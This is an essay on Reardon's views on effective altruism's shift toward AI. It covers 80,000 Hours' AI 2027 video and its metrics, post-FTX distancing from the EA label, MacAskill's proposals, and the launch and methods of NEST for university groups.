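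The process hasn't disappeared, though. In 2026 80,000 Hours still lists factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems, alongside loss of control over AI and extreme concentrations of power. Its career guide still takes readers through comparing causes for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism is also a partial answer to Reardon's question about who is left. One of its staff responded to the strategic shift by saying the centre would keep trying to increase the number of people who put EA principles into practice.

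How much this matters depends on whether people can do good work on AI knowing only the conclusion. An engineer fixing a known flaw in a model can, because that work doesn't require a theory of the good future. People who choose what an organisation works on, or who could do harm by accident, have more use for one. 80,000 Hours made much the same point in its announcement, saying EA thinking was especially important for people at AI companies and those who steer organisations. They seem unlikely to learn it if the places that recruit them leave it out.

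### The AI 2027 video

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours took its message to an audience that mostly knew nothing about EA by launching a YouTube channel, AI in Context. The channel's first video, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), retold AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The scenario might end in human extinction or, in a better outcome, in an unprecedented concentration of power. Messinger led the project, and she and Reardon discussed it in an episode of Expected Volume that he ranks among their best.

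Reardon also criticised the video in writing. In a review of the programme, 80,000 Hours (2025) summarised his critique as mostly about the video "not making an argument". The complaint fits his distinction between process and conclusion. A story can make a disaster vivid without giving viewers reasons to think it likely, and they can't check reasons they haven't heard.

The producers chose to tell a story because they wanted a video that people would watch even if they didn't yet know or trust 80,000 Hours. They thought a video on why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on existing trust. A forum commenter had the opposite intuition, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an argument with explicit assumptions. Both may be right, since people will watch a story from strangers without believing it.

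The team had expected the video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December it had 8.9 million, and people had watched it for a total of 1.4 million hours. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or roughly $0.11 per hour watched.

The value of an hour of watching is much harder to estimate. The producers guessed that it was between a third and a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour of reading the website. On those guesses, the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between $0.33 and $33. They said that even $33 was at the lower end of the range for programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. But they had no good data on who was watching or whether it changed what anyone did, and they weren't sure what they wanted viewers to do. When a commenter asked about this, the team replied that it didn't know how much impact it was having and that this was its biggest open question.

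The viewing figures show that the video got attention cheaply, but Reardon was asking what people would understand at the end of it. The team could find out by asking a sample of viewers, a few months later, to explain why AI might be dangerous and to say what they had done about it.

An academic who works on AI governance followed the video's links to a job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The academic estimated that if 1% of viewers considered changing careers, tens of thousands of people might follow this route. The academic also thought young, inexperienced people needed much clearer warnings about working for companies trying to be the first to build AGI.

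A member of 80,000 Hours' staff responded to similar criticism by saying that the job board lists jobs it considers promising ways to do good, and doesn't list jobs making models more capable at the leading AI companies. The staff member added that the board might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse, if the board's users would do better because they typically have an EA background, but couldn't think of such a case. Someone arriving from YouTube is likely to lack that background, and 80,000 Hours can count on it less as its audience grows. This makes Reardon's worry about recruits more concrete than anything in his essay does.

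He didn't object to video as such. He preferred the channel's second long film, which was about "MechaHitler", the name Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had given itself. He later praised another video, about a boardroom conflict, for showing what people who try to put goodness first face when they intervene in AI. In that comment he called himself a "sometimes-helper and sometimes-hater" of the channel's work.

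### Reardon's later concession

Reardon has since defended 80,000 Hours against a critic who found its list of problems bizarre. He replied on the forum that five of the eight problems the critic had named came under the heading "Emerging Priorities", and that neglected problems often look strange. The comment is probably from 2026, when 80,000 Hours was using that heading on its site.

Apparently in the same exchange, Reardon agreed that EA had lost something but wrote that 80,000 Hours had "a strong argument" that the world had gained enough to make up for it. The argument is that people drawn into AI safety and other unusual areas will do more good than the people put off by those priorities would have done. He said he had talked to 80,000 Hours about this and that it had made the trade consciously.

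This qualifies his position without reversing it. He called the argument strong but presented it as theirs, and he gave no evidence that the gain had outweighed the loss. His essay had already allowed that playing down EA could be worth the loss. He went further by adding that EA is not "self recommending", meaning that EA's own reasoning can sometimes favour acting under uncertainty over more cause prioritisation. If so, 80,000 Hours could be right to foreground the conclusion even by the process he was defending. Nobody in particular would then be responsible for teaching that process, and he founded NEST to do some of the teaching himself.

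## Defending effective altruism and founding NEST

NEST can only teach students about effective altruism if they will attend something with that name. Reardon thinks EA's own members have made this harder. In the sixth of his *12 Theses on EA*, he says he wrote a three-part series on EA and self-hatred because effective altruists were mainly responsible for the movement's loss of reputation. He means the many who "blamed and hedged and jumped ship" after FTX collapsed, not the few who did something wrong. Each had a story about why leaving was principled or strategic, and he finds it suspicious that so many reached that conclusion at once.

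In *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, Reardon examines the psychology of people who called themselves effective altruists until November 2022 and "EA adjacent" afterwards. He objects when they dodge direct questions about the label, though he doesn't mind if they quietly stop using it. His examples were two senior people at the AI company Anthropic who answered as if they barely knew the movement, although both had well-known ties to it. Anyone who knows enough to ask can usually look up the answer, so dodging makes EA seem like something to hide. He would accept a guarded reply, such as saying that you were involved for some years, still like the core ideas and see your present work as separate. When a commenter pointed out that one of the two displays her membership of a giving pledge on her website, Reardon agreed that most of this behaviour isn't deliberate.

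He considers several causes. People who were at university during the arguments over racism and sexism may have learnt to fear guilt by association. Some may have hired communications advisers who told them to offend nobody. Others use a private definition of EA that covers only fanatics. But he thinks trauma explains most of it. Early members had watched a student club grow in about ten years into a movement with tens of thousands of people and, by his figure, more than $40 billion behind it. Then over half the money disappeared within days. EA was the centre of their world, so they assumed everyone else was blaming it too, though Reardon thinks outsiders barely know it exists.

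That makes it hard to see how effective altruists could have ruined their reputation with the general public. His argument works better for a smaller audience of students, journalists and officials who know some effective altruists and are influenced by them. He has no polling on either group.

Reardon sees a similar self-hatred in individuals. He writes in *12 Theses on EA* that some very talented people are so harsh on themselves that they stop working for months, and then feel worse about the good they aren't doing. He wants them to see altruism as an opportunity to do something great, and says Bill Gates isn't wracked with guilt while running his foundation.

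### Unease before FTX

Many people disliked the label long before FTX. A commenter on *12 Theses on EA* said that effective altruists had always criticised themselves, and that some leaders had never seemed committed to a single lasting community. The commenter cited a 2017 conversation between the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. Another commenter, working in Britain, recalled in the discussion of *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* that even before 2020 there was a strong norm against calling yourself an EA. One reason was that EA was supposed to be a question about how to do good, and a question is an odd thing to have as an identity. Reardon called "I don't do labels" a non-answer, because you can always say how far a label fits.

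Other commenters had reasons for distancing themselves from EA that more courage wouldn't address. One had promoted EA since 2012 but stopped after raising concerns about racism with staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and getting what seemed a weak response, though another user disputed the facts behind the complaint. The same commenter compared saying "I'm an EA" to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you're a Christian. A newcomer who found EA after FTX refused the label because outsiders would picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech. Another commenter thought Anthropic's staff had a simpler motive, since many effective altruists still debate whether anyone should try to build AGI and Anthropic has already taken a position.

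These are anecdotes, but so is most of Reardon's evidence, and someone who arrived after FTX collapsed can't be suffering from the collapse. He is more convincing when he says that each time a respected person stops using the name "effective altruist", the people who keep it look a little stranger, whatever the reason for the departure.

### Reputation and popularity

Reardon does think reputation matters. Posting as Mjreard, he argued that you should earn one by how you act, such as by being honest, fair, diligent and attentive. Popularity depends on what you choose to do, and he thinks it shouldn't influence the choice. His example was hiring a much-maligned former convict who was the best person for the job. If you turn that person down because of what others will think, he argued, you have no principled reason to keep defending shrimp or future generations, which also attracts mockery.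 He added that people would rightly trust you less if they knew you made decisions this way.

This is harder to apply when many groups share a name. Manuel Allgaier, a former director of EA Germany, argued for some caution in a reply to *Maybe do the thing you wish CEA would do* (2026), by the forum user alejoacelas. He recommended that anyone using the EA brand in public first tell CEA or a professional local organiser, since a project can hurt other EA organisations in ways its founders overlook. Reardon's complaint about people who drop the name also relies on the fact that one member's use of it affects the others. Reardon accepts this downside. He thinks there should be unpopular effective altruists and unpopular EA organisations, and that they shouldn't all be managing one another's image.

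He also wants effective altruists to answer their critics. Some critics fear that once EA has dealt with malaria and caged hens, it will demand more and more until everyone lives on potatoes in a hugely overcrowded world. Reardon replies in *12 Theses on EA* that EA respects moral limits and has influence because the problems it chooses are glaring, so as those problems are solved, people will disagree more about what to do next and the movement will lose influence. AI risk is an awkward case for this argument, because EA took it up well before most people found it obvious.

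Reardon welcomes some criticism from inside the movement. Posting as Mjreard, he praised a critique of animal welfare work because its author still thought the problem was important, planned to keep working on it and trusted others to respond to evidence. He says most criticism on the forum lacks those qualities. He agreed that the evidence for one project, stunning shrimp before slaughter, looked "terrifyingly thin".

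### "Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again"

By early 2026 Reardon thought EA was about to recover. In *Effective Altruism Will Be Great Again*, he compared the mood to that of 2022, when someone with a plausible idea could expect to get money and start work. Anthropic's founders had committed to giving away most of their wealth, so large sums might soon be available again. Reardon admitted that some risks were the same too, since people now worried about an AI bubble as they once had about a crypto bubble.

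Much of the essay is about what EA lost in between. Two changes had begun before FTX. EA organisations became more professional, because spending billions of dollars requires offices, salaries and allies, and they stopped expecting recruits to give up meat or pledge their income. Most of the movement's leading figures also came to agree that AI mattered more than anything else. Together, these changes made the philosophy look unnecessary. An AI safety nonprofit can hire an accountant without first taking them through global poverty, animal welfare and nuclear near-misses. Reardon calls this "sequence thinking", by which he means concentrating on the next step and treating the earlier ones as settled.

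He thought it was well worth trying because no movement can wait for everyone to share its outlook. But FTX scared people away from the alternative, and the experiment became "the only lifeboat in a storm". He fears, as he did in his essay on EA's soul, that the means will displace the ends.

Reardon argues that a revival needs people who work out for themselves what a better world would look like and tell the current leaders where they are wrong. He doesn't expect to attract them with comfortable, well-defined research jobs. He is glad to have MacAskill thinking about these questions but says MacAskill shouldn't still be near the top of the movement. He thinks EA will be winning when a new generation has surpassed the group that started it at Oxford.

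Reardon's evidence is that the people he most admires tend to say they started the same way. They wanted to do good, read the philosopher Peter Singer and old 80,000 Hours articles, argued about puzzles, and developed judgement that they now use all day. But people who joined early had few other ways in, and he chose whom to ask. To know whether the philosophy made them better at their jobs, you would have to compare them with equally able people who came in through a course on AI.

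One commenter asked whether EA had suited a social setting that no longer exists, in which case repeating what its founders did would not regrow the community.

### What EA offers specialists outside AI

Another commenter agreed that AI was probably the most important issue of the time but had followed EA's earlier advice and built a career in another field. The commenter still held EA's values but got less out of the community than in 2022. A global health specialist with time for two conferences a year will learn more from other global health specialists than from people who work on AI. To illustrate the change, the commenter gave the example of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. Its predecessor had brought doctoral students from many fields to Oxford for a month to work on how to do the most good. Forethought now studies the transition to superintelligent AI,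 mostly with its own staff.

The commenter also said that funding outside AI had dried up, but another user showed that this was wrong. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had added $175 million to its existing $100 million for GiveWell for 2026. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had directed $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. The first commenter conceded the point about large organisations but said there were still fewer fellowships and grants for individuals than five years earlier.

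Reardon mostly accepted the complaint about conferences. He doubted that EA had ever helped established specialists more than their own field's events did. He thought EA helps people choose a field when they are young, and later keeps them informed and motivated about the world's needs as a whole. The two of them agreed that EA had more promise as a moral community, or as something like a debate team, than as a professional association. One of the first events Reardon designed for his new project was a reading followed by a sermon or a debate.

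This is a reasonable answer, but a busy malaria researcher could accept it and still stay at home. It makes more sense to start with students, who haven't chosen a field yet.

### MacAskill's alternative

MacAskill also wants to revive EA's intellectual life, but with a focus on the transition to a society with AGI. In 2025 he proposed that EA take on the job of making that transition go well, rather than fade away now that AI safety is a field of its own or return to its original causes. This would include questions that AI safety groups often leave out, such as whether AI systems deserve rights, what character they should have, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and who should govern space. EA would also continue its work on poverty, animals, AI safety and biosecurity.

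He suggested that perhaps 30% or more of what EA courses teach should cover causes beyond the four established ones, and that about half of EA's online debate should concern the transition. He also suggested that around 15% of people in EA might work mainly on the newer causes at first, rising to 30% or more.

MacAskill and Reardon agree on a lot. Both think effective altruists worry too much about public relations, and MacAskill also suspects that student groups have gone too far in replacing EA with AI safety. He reasons that a 20-year-old may need three years to contribute anything to AI safety, and by then it could be too late to help with the most urgent technical work. He thinks questions about power and rights will still matter then, and that university is a good time to think hard about strange ideas.

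MacAskill and Reardon disagree about how much to decide in advance. MacAskill worries that "principles-first" EA can become an excuse for keeping the same old causes, so he wants to introduce people to new ones. Reardon would rather teach people to compare causes and accept whatever they choose. MacAskill's plan is easier to turn into a course, and alejoacelas drafted a curriculum from it within a week of another forum user suggesting one. It also depends more on continued AI progress, which MacAskill acknowledges could stall. Reardon's plan avoids that risk but could leave students debating familiar causes because they haven't heard of the neglected ones.

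### How NEST works

Reardon and Sarah Bluhm announced NEST in June 2026. They planned to work intensively with seven North American universities, chosen from a longer list, and to run three multi-day workshops for a wider range of organisers. They named 13 places where they especially wanted to find people, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Michigan and Toronto. Reardon said Europe was too far away, physically and culturally, for such close involvement.

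In the announcement, Reardon says many groups at the universities on the longer list have only one to three committed members, who don't find the groups especially rewarding, and some universities have no group at all. He thinks that each campus could justify at least one full-time organiser, but that few people have the knowledge, judgement, sociability and work ethic to do the job well. NEST therefore coaches student organisers one to one and hopes to hire full-time ones. It gives each group up to $20,000 for expenses, or up to $140,000 across all seven. He wants the events to be fun, and sees no reason for EA to hold back when consulting firms throw cocktail parties.

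The teaching material includes a list of about 200 concepts from economics, philosophy, game theory and statistics, along with a library of articles. Organisers should know these well enough to lead a discussion on almost anything, but NEST encourages them to write their own reading lists and invite people who disagree with EA.

*Opening a Soul-Saving Shop* contains Reardon's practical advice for finding members. Organisers can set up a table and offer to donate to a charity of each passer-by's choice, with the amount based on something silly, such as how many push-ups the person does, and then ask why they chose that charity. They can also hold meetups for fans of popular science channels, or talks with titles like "Should Vegans Eat Beef?" The aim is to start one-to-one or small-group conversations, where he thinks most of the learning happens.

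He tells organisers to regard it as a wild success if 2% of a campus engages meaningfully with the group. His other estimates suggest why. He thinks a campus has at least 20 people who already know and like EA, and three to ten times as many who enjoy big questions, for a total of roughly 80 to 220. On a campus of 10,000 students, 2% is 200, so a group would have to reach nearly everyone he expects to be interested. On a campus of 40,000, 2% is 800, far more than his minimum estimate implies.

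A forum user doubted that one programme could suit everyone, saying that about half the potential audience thinks AI is clearly the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is clearly overhyped. Reardon welcomed the disagreement and replied that EA should be where people form a view of the world, and that people in AI safety badly need to understand why most educated people don't expect AI to transform the world. The user agreed that this would make a good session but asked what to do next, since any more concrete topic could fail to interest half the audience. The user added that people worried about AI used to feel they had time to explore other causes.

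Small conversations and self-written reading lists help with this because members don't all have to follow the same course. But they don't help much with a student who expects AGI in three years and thinks an evening on malaria is a waste of time, and Reardon can only hope that such a student enjoys arguing about it.

### Judging groups without counting jobs

Many programmes count the participants who go on to jobs or fellowships at particular organisations. Reardon thinks this is too prescriptive and discourages people from forming their own views. He also says people can lose up to a fifth of their best hours to metrics and detailed planning. MacAskill has a similar doubt about measuring the health of EA's culture, and compares caring for that culture to looking after a plant.

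When Reardon visits a group, he asks whether its members argue back in ways that impress him, or teach him something new that could be very important. He would also think he had failed if very few participants went on to do ambitious, high-impact work. He intends to be generous about what counts as such work, as long as they have thought seriously about doing a lot of good.

Organisers can't satisfy this standard by pushing members into jobs, but they might satisfy it by recruiting people who argue the way Reardon likes. He has admitted that it will be hard to keep his own bias out of the standard. The minimum standard isn't defined by a number, and NEST will need several years to find out whether it has met that minimum.

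A commenter asked how this differed from the principles-first work that CEA already does. Reardon thinks CEA takes seriously the idea that discussing priorities may not be the best use of people's time, and so counts a programme as successful when participants take certain jobs or actions. He has committed himself to getting people to engage with EA ideas for their own sake. "I'm not maximizing impact. I'm maximizing EA ideas," he wrote. Asked whether he still cared about outcomes, he said he did, and that he expected a lively, permissive community to produce better ones than careful planning would.

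A CEA group and a NEST group might therefore have much the same discussion. The difference would matter more if someone had to decide whether to keep funding a group that had excellent arguments but hardly any career changes. Reardon doesn't present the two organisations as rivals, and he thinks CEA's staff would agree that they are spread too thin.

### Funding and first results

In July 2026 alejoacelas listed NEST, BlueDot and Kairos (which supports university AI safety groups) among the most exciting projects to come out of EA in recent years, and described all three as loosely spun out of CEA. A reader asked who funded NEST, having heard that Open Philanthropy was losing interest in EA community building. In reply, alejoacelas listed funders that support such work in general. Reardon has referred to "my funders" without naming them, and the launch announcement doesn't name them either.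 He has promised not to judge people by how far they agree with him or his funders. It's hard to tell how difficult that promise will be to keep without knowing who the funders are.

The largest effort Reardon had helped publicise by late 2026 was *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, a list of 79 autumn meetups at universities in 15 countries. The list appeared on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and Reardon posted the call for organisers and the timetable on the EA Forum. It included at least ten of the 13 universities NEST had singled out, as well as many campuses NEST doesn't coach. Attendees didn't need to have read anything or to consider themselves effective altruists.

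Some of the groups barely existed yet. The organiser at Caltech wanted to revive EA there and asked for help, and Columbia hadn't officially recognised its chapter. At Colgate, the host promised to wait outside for half an hour even if nobody came. The list went out before the meetups, so it doesn't show how many students turned up or came back for a second meeting.
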